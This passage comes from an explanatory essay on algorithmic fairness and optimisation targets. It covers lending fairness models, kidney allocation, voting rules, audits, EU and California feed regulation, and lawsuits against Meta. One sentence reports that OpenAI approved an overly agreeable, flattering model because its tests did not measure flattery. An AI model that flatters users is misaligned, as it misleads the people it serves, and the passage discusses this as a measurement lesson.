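| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% | 50% |

If p is the base rate, t the share of reoffenders flagged and f the share of others flagged, the last row equals

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

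When t and f are the same in both groups, the result still depends on the base rate p, so it is equal across groups only if their base rates match or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Selection rates are also unequal, since the tool flags 50 people in group A and 20 or 32 in group B.

The proof concerns recorded reoffending, which for COMPAS means arrests, so some of the difference in base rates may come from policing. A tool can also be well calibrated to a poor label, like the hospital score that predicted medical costs. None of these measures covers what happens to people after the decision.

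### When a loan harms the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what fairness rules do to borrowers' later credit scores. In their main example, repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A refusal leaves it unchanged. For someone with a probability p of repaying, the average change from getting a loan is

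75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

An applicant gains from a loan on average only if p, the probability of repayment, is more than two-thirds. A lender that earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £4,000 on a default makes an average of 5,000p − 4,000 pounds, so it lends only when p is above 0.8. Applicants with p between two-thirds and 0.8 would gain on average from loans the lender won't make. Below two-thirds, both the applicant and the lender lose on average.

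The next table applies these formulas to two invented groups. Group A makes up 18 per cent of applicants and group B the rest.

| Chance of repaying | Lender's average profit | Average change in score | Per 100 in group A | Per 100 in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | £750 | +63.75 | 0 | 70 |
| 90% | £500 | +52.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 82% | £100 | +34.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 75% | −£250 | +18.75 | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | −£1,000 | −15 | 20 | 0 |
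| 40% | −£2,000 | −60 | 40 | 10 |

Without intervention, the lender approves 20 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B. Group A's average score, including people the lender refuses, rises by 10.5 points. Approving 40 per cent of group A would raise the average by 14.25 points. Beyond that, extra loans reduce the gain, to 11.25 points at 60 per cent and 5.25 at 70 per cent. At 80 per cent, the average falls below its starting level. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between the approval rate and the change in average score the outcome curve.

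Suppose a regulator requires equal selection rates. The most profitable common rate is 70 per cent. To reach it, the lender approves group A applicants with a 40 per cent chance of repaying and turns away the group B applicants with an 82 per cent chance. Group A's average gain halves to 5.25 points and group B's falls from 51.5 to 44.6, so the rule leaves both groups worse off.

The smaller group A is, the more the lender changes group A's approval rate to match group B's. If group A made up 4 per cent of applicants, the lender would approve 90 per cent of each group, and group A's average score would fall by 6.75 points.

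Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the same sample of American credit scores, from 2003, that Milli and colleagues used to study social burden. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity raised it by about as much as lending purely for profit did. When a default cost ten times as much, no rule lowered their average score. At that ratio, a lender seeking only profit requires about a 91 per cent chance of repayment, so it refuses many people who would benefit from a loan. They are the first to receive loans under a rule that makes it lend more.

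The scores and repayment rates in this test are real, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The result shows that equal selection rates don't always help the disadvantaged group, but it doesn't establish that they usually harm it.

Equality of opportunity can also do harm. If a few people in group A are very safe borrowers and the rest are very risky, the lender may already approve a larger share of those who would repay in group A than in group B. Equalising those shares can then mean fewer loans for group A.

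The case for fairness rules is stronger when a lender underestimates a group's chance of repaying. If applicants it rates at 60 per cent actually have a 75 per cent chance, loans that seem likely to lower their credit scores by an average of 15 points will raise them by almost 19.

Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, while capping the profit the lender gives up. In the example, approving 40 per cent of group A would cost the lender £5,000 for every 100 members. Unlike a parity rule, this target never rewards a loan that is predicted to hurt the borrower, but its results depend on how accurately the model estimates the effects of loans.

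### Loans that create better customers

Lending below the cut-off may pay in the long run. A loan to an applicant with a 78 per cent chance of repaying loses the lender £100 on average. But suppose repaying the first loan raises that chance to 88 per cent. A second loan then earns £400 on average, and the lender can refuse anyone who defaulted on the first. Over both rounds, the lender expects to make £212 per applicant.

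Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo studied this effect with the same kind of credit data in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026). They gave the lender a target that combined profit with the rejection rate of the worse-off group, and varied the weight on the rejection rate from 0 to 1. Once scores had changed, every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher weight would have been better for the lender or the applicants and worse for neither. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same.

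The result depends on how the target expresses fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead penalised the gap between the two groups' rejection rates, the lender narrowed it partly by refusing more white applicants, who were the majority. The lender did best when it ignored fairness. The comparison also starts only after scores have changed, so it omits what the lender lost on the first round of loans.

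Their most worrying finding is that a lender aiming for accuracy can appear to improve by harming applicants, because the harm makes them easier to classify, as happened with the radiotherapy model. Refusing someone with a 48 per cent chance of repaying is a mistake almost half the time. If a loan they default on lowers that chance to 20 per cent, refusing them next time is a mistake only one time in five. In a simulation where scores could fall but never rise, a lender that measured accuracy appeared to improve as Black applicants became less creditworthy, while one that measured profit did not.

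### Users who leave

An unfair result can also drive people out of the data. Suppose a language app sets one difficulty level for everybody. Beginners want level 1, advanced learners want level 3, and a user's loss is the square of the gap between the level they want and the level they get. The level that minimises average loss is the average of the levels current users want. With equal numbers in each group, the app sets level 2, and everyone has a loss of 1.

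Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analysed this kind of problem. In their model, the number of users in a group changes each round as follows:

next round's users = current users × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss rises. One of their examples uses e^(−loss), so 37 per cent of users stay when the loss is 1. Suppose 1,000 newcomers join each group every round, and the app starts with 1,800 advanced learners and 1,200 beginners. It sets the level at 2.2, which suits advanced learners better, so a larger share of them stays and the next level is slightly higher. After ten rounds, 71 per cent of users are advanced and the level is 2.42. The level keeps rising towards 3, even though equal numbers join each group.

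Equal treatment at the start doesn't prevent this. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that began with 1,000 users in each of two groups and was about equally accurate for both. Small random differences in accuracy grew, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared. They also proved that an equal split is unstable whenever improving service for one group worsens it enough for the other.

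A target that minimises the loss of the worse-served group would keep the app at level 2, and the two groups would become equal in size. But many companies don't know which group a user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore minimise the worst average loss over many possible reweightings of the users. If every group makes up at least a share α of users, it is enough to consider reweightings within a distance of (1/α − 1)² from the actual mix, measured by the chi-squared divergence. This limit is 16 when α is 20 per cent. The method gives more weight to users with high losses without the company having to know their group.

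The method raised minority users' satisfaction in a test of text autocomplete with paid online workers. One weakness is that it also gives more weight to faulty records and to people typing nonsense, since these can cause high losses too.

### Ways to add up welfare

Protecting the worst-served group is one of several kinds of social welfare function. Suppose a city can choose one of three training programmes for two neighbourhoods of equal size. The table shows each neighbourhood's average income after each programme, in thousands of pounds, as a rough measure of welfare.

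| Programme | Poorer neighbourhood | Richer neighbourhood | Sum | Double weight on the poorer | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | **50** | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 48 | **64** | 16 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 | 38 | 56 | **18** |

The sum ranks programme 1 first, because it doesn't depend on who gets the money. Maximin, which counts only the worst-off, ranks programme 3 first. Giving priority to the worse-off while still counting everyone else ranks programme 2 first. The double weight is one way to do that, and adding up the square roots of the incomes gives the same result.

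In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2019) recommends giving the most weight to the worst-off person and progressively less to people who are better off. This rule satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their order. Such a transfer doesn't change the plain sum, and it doesn't change the maximin score when neither person is the worst-off. More strangely, maximin ranks a world where everyone has 1 above a world where one person has 0 and everyone else has 100.

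An algorithm can sometimes distribute outcomes more evenly without making the average much worse. Weng trained a simulated traffic light at a junction with eight lanes, first to minimise the average wait and then to minimise a weighted total that counted the longest waits most. The second version spread the waiting much more evenly and raised the average wait by only 1.5 per cent.

### Equal treatment and welfare can come apart

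If a fourth programme left both neighbourhoods on £9,000, it would rank first on a parity measure alone because it would eliminate the gap between them, even though everyone would be poorer than under any of the other three.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, found that tightening a parity constraint on a classifier can make both groups worse off, as it did in the lending example. Always preferring the "more fair" classifier will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which is that we should prefer an option if it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

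Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, had earlier proposed working out the weights that a fairness constraint implicitly places on people's welfare, much as economists did for Mexico's PROGRESA payments. In the lending example, approving group A applicants with a 75 per cent chance of repaying costs the lender £250 each and raises their scores by 18.75 points on average, so approval makes sense if a point is worth at least £13.33. For applicants with a 60 per cent chance, no positive value per point justifies the loan, because it lowers both their scores and the lender's profit.

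Patty and Penn connect the statistical measures of fairness to what individuals would want. They call an algorithm envy-free if nobody about to face it would rather belong to the other group. When people in both groups care equally about the outcome, an envy-free algorithm must have equal error rates. Predictive parity corresponds to a similar test applied after the decision. These results give both measures a moral rationale. But envy concerns only how one group fares relative to the other, so a court that jailed every defendant would still be envy-free.

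A fairness constraint can also distract from a bad target. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that matches drivers with passengers to keep wages low. Equalising drivers' pay across races would satisfy a parity test but leave wages low.

Equal treatment is still a reason to want parity. A defendant can reasonably object to a court that makes more mistakes about people of their race, whatever the effect on anyone's later welfare. But a lender that says its rule will *help* a group needs evidence about what happens to the group.

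### If people respond, can base rates be equalised?

The impossibility result for equal error rates and predictive parity assumes that base rates are fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) ask what happens when people choose how to behave knowing how an institution will judge them.

Suppose an inspector approves 80 per cent of firms that comply with a safety rule and 20 per cent of firms that don't. Complying therefore raises a firm's chance of approval by 60 percentage points, and a firm will comply if

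cost of complying ≤ 0.6 × value of approval

In this example, costs in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1,000. The average cost is zero in group X, so half the firms there would gain from complying anyway, and £1,000 in group Y. The costs come from Penn and Patty's first example, but the units and the values for approval are invented here.

| | Group X | Group Y, same value | Group Y, higher value |
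|---|---|---|---|
| Value of approval to the firm | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,667 |
| Firms that comply | 73% | 34% | 73% |
| Approved firms that comply | 91% | 68% | 91% |

Error rates are equal in every column. Predictive parity fails when approval is worth the same to both groups, and holds when it is worth more to group Y. Penn and Patty prove that an institution can always achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity in this way if it can adjust the rewards or penalties attached to its decisions. The older theorem is still true, but an institution that can change base rates can avoid the case it covers.

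Equalising compliance here creates a new kind of unequal treatment, because the same approval now brings a group Y firm more than twice the reward. This is unavoidable when one group faces higher costs across the board, as here. In other cases, equal stakes are enough to equalise compliance. If costs in group X still averaged zero but varied twice as much, a large enough reward would bring compliance to 84 per cent in both groups. In a third example, equal stakes equalise compliance only by punishing it, which lowers it to 16 per cent in both groups.

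Institutions already vary stakes in some settings, for example when courts scale fines to income. Varying them by race or sex would be far more contentious, and in many places illegal. The approach also works only if people know the rule in advance and can act on it. It can't help with a diagnosis or a past conviction, so it gives little guidance on COMPAS, which started the argument. Where the institution can see what compliance costs, a £1,000 grant to firms with high costs might achieve the same result and be easier to defend.

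### Equal approvals and unequal wealth

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates lending over a much longer period. It models 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on American census data in which men are richer. People who repay a loan become wealthier, and groups apply more often as they get richer or see more approvals. The lender learns its policy by reinforcement learning.

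The researchers compared several targets that each combined profit with a measure of how the two groups were doing, either in wealth or in the share of creditworthy applicants approved. The table gives averages over ten runs for a lender that accounts for how people respond to its policy.

| What the lender aims for besides profit | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.50 | 1,181 |
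| A small gap in approval rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| A small gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 |
| High total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 |
| High wealth in the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 |

Equalising approval rates barely changed the result. The lender met that goal early and then went back to maximising profit. Men still applied about four times as often, so they got about four times as many loans per person. The rule covered only people who applied, and women gradually stopped applying. Penalising the wealth gap nearly closed it, and almost everyone got a loan at some point, but profit fell by about a third.

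In the maximin runs (last row), women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's. But a true maximin target would reward helping men once they became the poorer group, so this apparent failure may be due more to how the program learned than to the target.

Palit and colleagues describe the simulator as a test bed, not a universal recipe. It assumes that borrowers lose nothing when they default, so extra lending can't hurt them. This makes a policy that lends to nearly everyone look better than it would if defaults did lasting damage.

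### Can anyone trust the long-run models?

The models differ in their assumptions about basic facts. A default lowers a borrower's credit score by 150 points in Liu and colleagues' model but doesn't change it in Palit and colleagues'. Being refused a loan doesn't lower the score in either model, but lowers it by 50 points in Valdrighi and colleagues' main simulations. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) points out that Liu and colleagues assume they know how a loan will change each person's score, and use the score as a proxy for financial well-being. A borrower's score could rise by 75 points even if they had to skip meals to make the repayments.

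These assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, loans would help anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of repaying. If it lowered the score by 300, loans would help only people with more than an 80 per cent chance. That is the lender's own cut-off, so every extra loan below it would do harm on average. Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending partly because changes in the wider economy might matter more than the lender's policy over longer periods.

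The usual reply is that ignoring later effects is also an assumption. A regulator who checks only this year's selection rates has no more evidence about those effects than Liu and colleagues had, and may not think to ask about them. This is a good reason to model the effects, but it doesn't make any particular model right. The critics are correct that nobody should use the figures of 75 and 150 to set a real cut-off.

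Lenders could replace some of these guesses with data by comparing the later finances of people who scored just above the cut-off with those of people who scored just below. The two sets of applicants should be similar in other ways, so most of the difference would come from the loan, and lenders wouldn't have to approve anyone at random. They could then estimate reasonably well what a slightly lower cut-off would do. They would learn much less about applicants far below the cut-off, who received the most harmful loans in the example with groups A and B.

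## Who should choose the target, and how can the choice be checked?

Even a lender that knew exactly how a loan would affect each borrower would have to decide how much profit to give up for the borrowers' sake. Most operators make such decisions themselves. The choice could instead belong to the people it affects, to experts, to an elected body or, for some systems, to each user.

An operator knows its own system and suffers for at least some of its mistakes, because customers can leave if it chooses badly. That is a good enough reason to let a music app choose its own target, since unhappy listeners can quickly switch to a rival. The argument is weak for lending, because the people with most to complain about are the applicants the lender turned away, who never became customers. Patients who need an organ can't leave either if there is only one national list.

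The people a system affects have a stronger claim to choose the target, because they live with the result. They also know things that nobody records, such as which bus stop feels unsafe after dark. But they disagree with one another, and some are hard to find. For example, a hospital that consults only the patients in its care programme will not hear from those its risk score left out.

Unlike most patients and voters, experts can predict what each target would do. But a surgeon's training doesn't settle how a year of life at 30 compares with a year at 65. It was a patient group that objected to the five-year limit in the UK liver score.

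An elected legislature can force an unwilling company to change, and voters can remove the legislators. But legislators are better at setting broad aims than numbers, and a majority may care little about a rare disease.

Letting each user choose works best when the choice affects nobody else. No patient can pick a personal rule for allocating kidneys, because a kidney that goes to one person can't go to another. Feeds are in between, because a reader can choose a calmer one, but politicians and publishers will keep writing for whatever ranking most people use. Many users never change a setting, so the company that picks the default still decides what they see.

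Each group is therefore better suited to some parts of the choice than to others. Legislators can set the aims and limits, the people affected can argue about the weights, and experts can forecast what each option would do. The United States divided the work roughly this way when it rewrote its rule for allocating donated kidneys.

### Ten years on a kidney rule

Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the effort to replace the US rule for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The old rule gave a kidney mainly to whichever compatible patient had waited longest, so one that might work for 30 years could go to someone likely to live for five. Congress had asked for a fair national system but left the details to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which brings together transplant centres, doctors and patients. One of its committees spent about a decade on a replacement.

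In 2007 the committee presented a score called Life Years from Transplant. Like the British liver score, it subtracted a patient's expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one. Patients objected at public meetings that older people would wait longer and might die waiting. A later proposal matched most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, which conflicted with federal law on age discrimination.

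The rule that took effect in December 2014 is a compromise. The best fifth of kidneys go first to the fifth of patients predicted by a formula to live longest after a transplant. The formula uses only four facts: age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. Most other kidneys still go largely by waiting time, which now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if a hospital took years to add them to the list. Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra priority.

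Statisticians simulated the proposals using past records and published who would gain and who would lose, so people could argue about predicted results as well as principles. After the change, more transplants went to Black patients and to patients who are hard to match, and fewer went to older patients.

The process took ten years, and during that time patients received kidneys under a rule that many of the participants thought wasteful. Professionals did most of the talking, because few people on dialysis can spend years attending committee meetings. The final rule saves fewer years of life than a rule that maximised them would, because it also serves other aims.

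Robinson also warns that a long debate about one question can draw attention away from others. This debate was about patients already on the list. At the time, many hospitals estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier and could delay when they joined the list. The network did not ban that adjustment until 2022.

### Models that vote

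Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried a quicker method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. For each donation, staff had to choose which organisation should get it, weighing the length of the drive against poverty, access to food and how recently each had received a delivery.

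The method had three steps:

1. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the food. Software used the answers to fit a model of that person's priorities. People could also write their own scoring rule, then choose whichever version represented them better.
2. For each new donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients. The top place earned the most points, the next place one fewer, and so on. This is called a Borda count.
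3. The system showed the recipients with the most points to a member of staff, who made the final decision.

Participants also said how much each group's votes should count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight. When the researchers ran the combined model on past donations, it sent more food than the staff had to poorer areas with worse access to food, without making the drives much longer. Participants felt the models represented them, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding.

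This took a small group several rounds of sessions over many months, for a single charity. The replay shows where the food would have gone but doesn't show whether anybody ate better. People who eat at the pantries had little direct say, because the organisations spoke for them. Participants also had to choose from a list of factors somebody had drawn up, so they could not vote for any factor missing from it.

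### Why no voting rule is perfect

Suppose a panel of five ranks three targets for a rule that allocates organs. Three members put need first, benefit second and waiting time last. The other two put benefit first, waiting time second and need last. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second.

| Target | Points from three members | Points from two members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
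| Need | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Benefit | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Waiting time | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Benefit wins when waiting time is on the list, even though waiting time comes last. If the organiser drops waiting time, need beats benefit by three votes to two. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the winner even if every voter's preferences stay the same.

Voting on two criteria at a time avoids this problem but can leave no winner. If one member ranks need first, then benefit, then waiting time; a second ranks benefit, waiting time, need; and a third ranks waiting time, need, benefit, then majorities prefer need to benefit, benefit to waiting time, and waiting time to need.

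In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some such fault is unavoidable. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everybody prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

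Participation can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, because the theorem allows for every possible set of rankings and real disagreements are often simpler. Suppose people are choosing a single weight between 0 and 1, and each has a favourite and likes other values less the further they are from it. If five people favour 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, then 0.4 beats any other value in a head-to-head majority vote. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. It doesn't apply to a rule that considers how much each person stands to gain or lose, but somebody then has to compare one person's losses with another's.

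### Checks that survive feedback

A target chosen fairly can still fail, and the system's records may not show the failure. A useful check needs some evidence that doesn't come from the system's decisions.

One way to audit a label is to compare it with another measure of what it is meant to represent, as researchers did when they compared medical costs with chronic illness. The second measure should not share the label's source of bias. Diagnosis counts, like costs, depend on who gets to see a doctor, so a hospital could instead examine 200 people drawn at random from each range of scores.

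Random exposure reveals outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants below its cut-off and approves 50 of them at random. Each of the 50 represents 20 applicants, so if 40 repay, the lender can estimate that about 80 per cent of the 1,000 would have repaid, give or take 11 percentage points.

A long-running holdout is a random group that keeps an old version of the system, or none at all, for months or years. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, describe a related experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. Pandora randomly gave nearly 35 million listeners different numbers of adverts and kept them in the same groups for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to adverts as a one-month test would have suggested, because many left gradually, so a manager relying on the short test would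 have run too many adverts.

Large companies can run such tests far more easily than outsiders. In the largest reranking trial, polarisation fell by an estimated 0.027 standard deviations. A researcher needs about 22,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small in a simple comparison. That would be a very large study for a university, but each group would be only 0.02 per cent of the users on a platform with 100 million. A holdout still misses some effects of a feed, because the people in it read posts written to suit everyone else's ranking.

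Operators also need to track outcomes that the system does not optimise, and to choose those outcomes before launch. A video app might ask a random sample of users each month whether they regret the time they spent. The tests OpenAI used to approve its overly agreeable model did not measure flattery, so good scores on them could not reveal the problem. But if managers' bonuses depend on the regret survey, it becomes another target, and staff may find ways to improve the answers without reducing regret.

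Someone must then record what this evidence was meant to test. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that a system's developers keep updating for as long as the system runs. In it, they state what the system optimises and why, who can change the target, what effects they expect, how they will measure those effects, and what would prompt a revision. They also log each change.

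A Reward Report for the British liver score might have stated that the score counted only five years of survival because only five years of data were available, and that this limit should be reviewed once there were ten. But nobody has to act on a Reward Report, and a company that writes its own can leave out anything embarrassing.

Outside audits are harder for companies to influence. NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds* describes an audit by a centre the school runs with Northeastern University. The audit found that 66 per cent of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard to find. The auditors could test these tools without Meta's help, but they would need its data or cooperation to find out how a ranking affects people over a year.

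### The case for not optimising

Some critics would rather drop the target than improve it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then decide their treatment from the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight important uses, including decisions about bail, hiring and child welfare, and found that the same seven objections applied to all eight:

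- A good prediction may be a poor guide to what will help.
- The label differs from what people care about.
- The people a system judges differ from those in its training data.
- Some futures are hard to predict at all.
- Accuracy varies between groups.
- People can't effectively challenge the result.
- People change their behaviour once the prediction matters.

In their view, better engineering would not easily remove these problems, so developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

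There is good evidence that people's futures are hard to predict. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about each family to predict how the families and their 15-year-olds were doing. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

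The first objection may matter more. Courts use predictions to jail defendants who seem likely to miss a hearing, but many people miss hearings because they forget. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed hearings in New York by 21 per cent. A model that only ranks defendants by risk does not compare jail with alternatives such as reminders.

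The people and rules that a model replaces have targets too. First come, first served rewards those who hear about a scheme early, and the old kidney rule put waiting above survival. A lottery treats everybody alike, which is a judgement that the differences between them shouldn't count. Human decisions can also be worse than those based on an algorithm's predictions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated from past New York cases that judges who followed an algorithm could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer defendants before trial, with no more missed hearings. Nobody could observe whether jailed defendants would have attended their hearings if released, so the estimate relies on comparing strict judges with lenient ones.

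This reply shows that a decision made without an algorithm isn't neutral, but developers still need to provide evidence for their systems, which they can do only by comparing them with the realistic alternatives, including the text message. The complaint that some decisions are hard to challenge also remains. A patient can check the four facts in the American kidney formula and argue about whether age belongs there, but a job applicant can't do the same with a model that scores thousands of features of a video interview.

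### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 leaves the choice of target to platforms but makes them explain it and answer for some of its effects. Under Article 27, online platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and say why some count for more than others. The largest, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties:

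- They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests (Article 38).
- Every year they must assess the serious risks that their systems create, including risks to physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them (Articles 34 and 35).
- They must pay for an independent audit each year and give approved researchers access to data (Articles 37 and 40).

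In July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, told Meta that Instagram and Facebook seemed to be in breach. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations among the features at issue. In the Commission's view, Meta did not properly assess the risk of compulsive use and disregarded information about how long children spend on the apps at night. The Commission also considers that Meta's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demand too much skill and effort from parents.

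The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The last demand directly concerns the target, but it doesn't specify what Meta should optimise for instead. Meta could comply by giving more weight to surveys, to posts from friends or to news, with very different results for users.

These findings are preliminary, and Meta can reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission’s crosshairs over addictive design* notes a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable. The Act names changes to recommender systems as one way to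 reduce risk, but platforms have some freedom to choose among reasonable measures.

### California's rule on feeds

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), passed in 2024, restricts what a feed may use as an input. Unless a parent consents, a platform may not show users it knows are minors a feed that selects users' posts using information about the minor or their device. Parents must also be able to limit time on such feeds, with a default of one hour a day. Minors can still search for content and request posts by particular creators. From January 2027, platforms must follow state rules for assessing whether a user is a minor.

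The law regulates data rather than the target, so it only loosely matches the worry about engagement. It appears to allow a feed that shows every teenager whatever gets the most clicks nationally. But without a parent's consent, it would forbid a feed that used a teenager's history to recommend what they would be glad to have seen.

The law has survived most of its challenges so far. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, declined to block the feed rules as a whole. It did block a provision that let parents hide like counts on posts, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately with evidence about their own systems. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the feed rules while those cases continue (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary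 Injunction*).

Later that month Davila also refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. The companies took their request to the Ninth Circuit in September. In its October reply, the state called personalised feeds "habit-forming" and "addictive", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

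### Is maximising engagement a form of speech?

The US First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to remove or demote posts in much the same way, but it did not decide how to treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

The companies argued that their feeds send a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. They added that people designed the systems and chose engagement as the objective. At a June hearing, their lawyer said that humans remain closely connected to the results (Courthouse News, *Tech companies ask to block California law restricting personalized feeds for minors*).

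Davila was not persuaded, reasoning that a platform makes a moral judgement about content when it bans hate speech but expresses no opinion about cats when it shows somebody cat videos. In Davila's view, the platform's feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", and choosing to maximise engagement does not in itself express a message. The privacy group EPIC, which had made a similar argument to the court, points out that engagement maximisation takes no account of a post's content.

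This ruling is compatible with the view that choosing a target requires moral reasons. American law protects messages, and a hospital that picks a cut-off makes a value judgement without sending anyone a message.

The comparison to a mirror is less convincing. Twitter's published weights counted a reply far more heavily than a like, and its algorithm chose political tweets that readers wanted less than those in a chronological list. A feed like that reflects some of a person's behaviour and magnifies parts of it. AEI, an American think tank, calls the line between moderating content and personalising it tenuous. That line would be hard to draw for a feed that favours compassionate posts and also learns what each reader likes. But a distorted reflection isn't necessarily a message, so the weakness of the mirror comparison doesn't prove the companies right.

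Teenagers may have their own rights here. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mackey (2026) argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that the law stops them from receiving other people's speech through recommendations. Davila replies that the posts stay on the platform and minors can search for them. That is a fair answer for a 15-year-old who wants a guitar lesson, but less so for one who doesn't yet know that a support group for their illness exists. The ruling is provisional, and Davila notes that further facts could change the outcome.

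### Verdicts and a court order

Other cases challenge platform design under ordinary state law. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), the jurors decided that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had covered up what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child.

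The New Mexico case then went to a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, who compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Huamani and Schuettler report that he also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and better age checks. The changes are to last five years, according to The Irish Times' *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing* (2026).

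None of those measures changes what the recommender maximises. Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so a teenager who spends two hours a day on Instagram could see the same posts in the same sequence as before. The order covers only children in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal.

Courts have reached different conclusions. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok.

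### Is the science good enough?

Sceptics say that judges and regulators acted before the evidence justified it. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a review by the American National Academies, did not find enough evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Turning X's algorithm on or off for seven weeks had no detectable effect on adults' well-being.

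There is better evidence that people use these services more than they want to. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, used an experiment and a model of habit and self-control to estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. Both studies concern adults, and neither separates the effect of the ranking from that of the rest of the app. They support screen-time breaks more directly than they support a new target.

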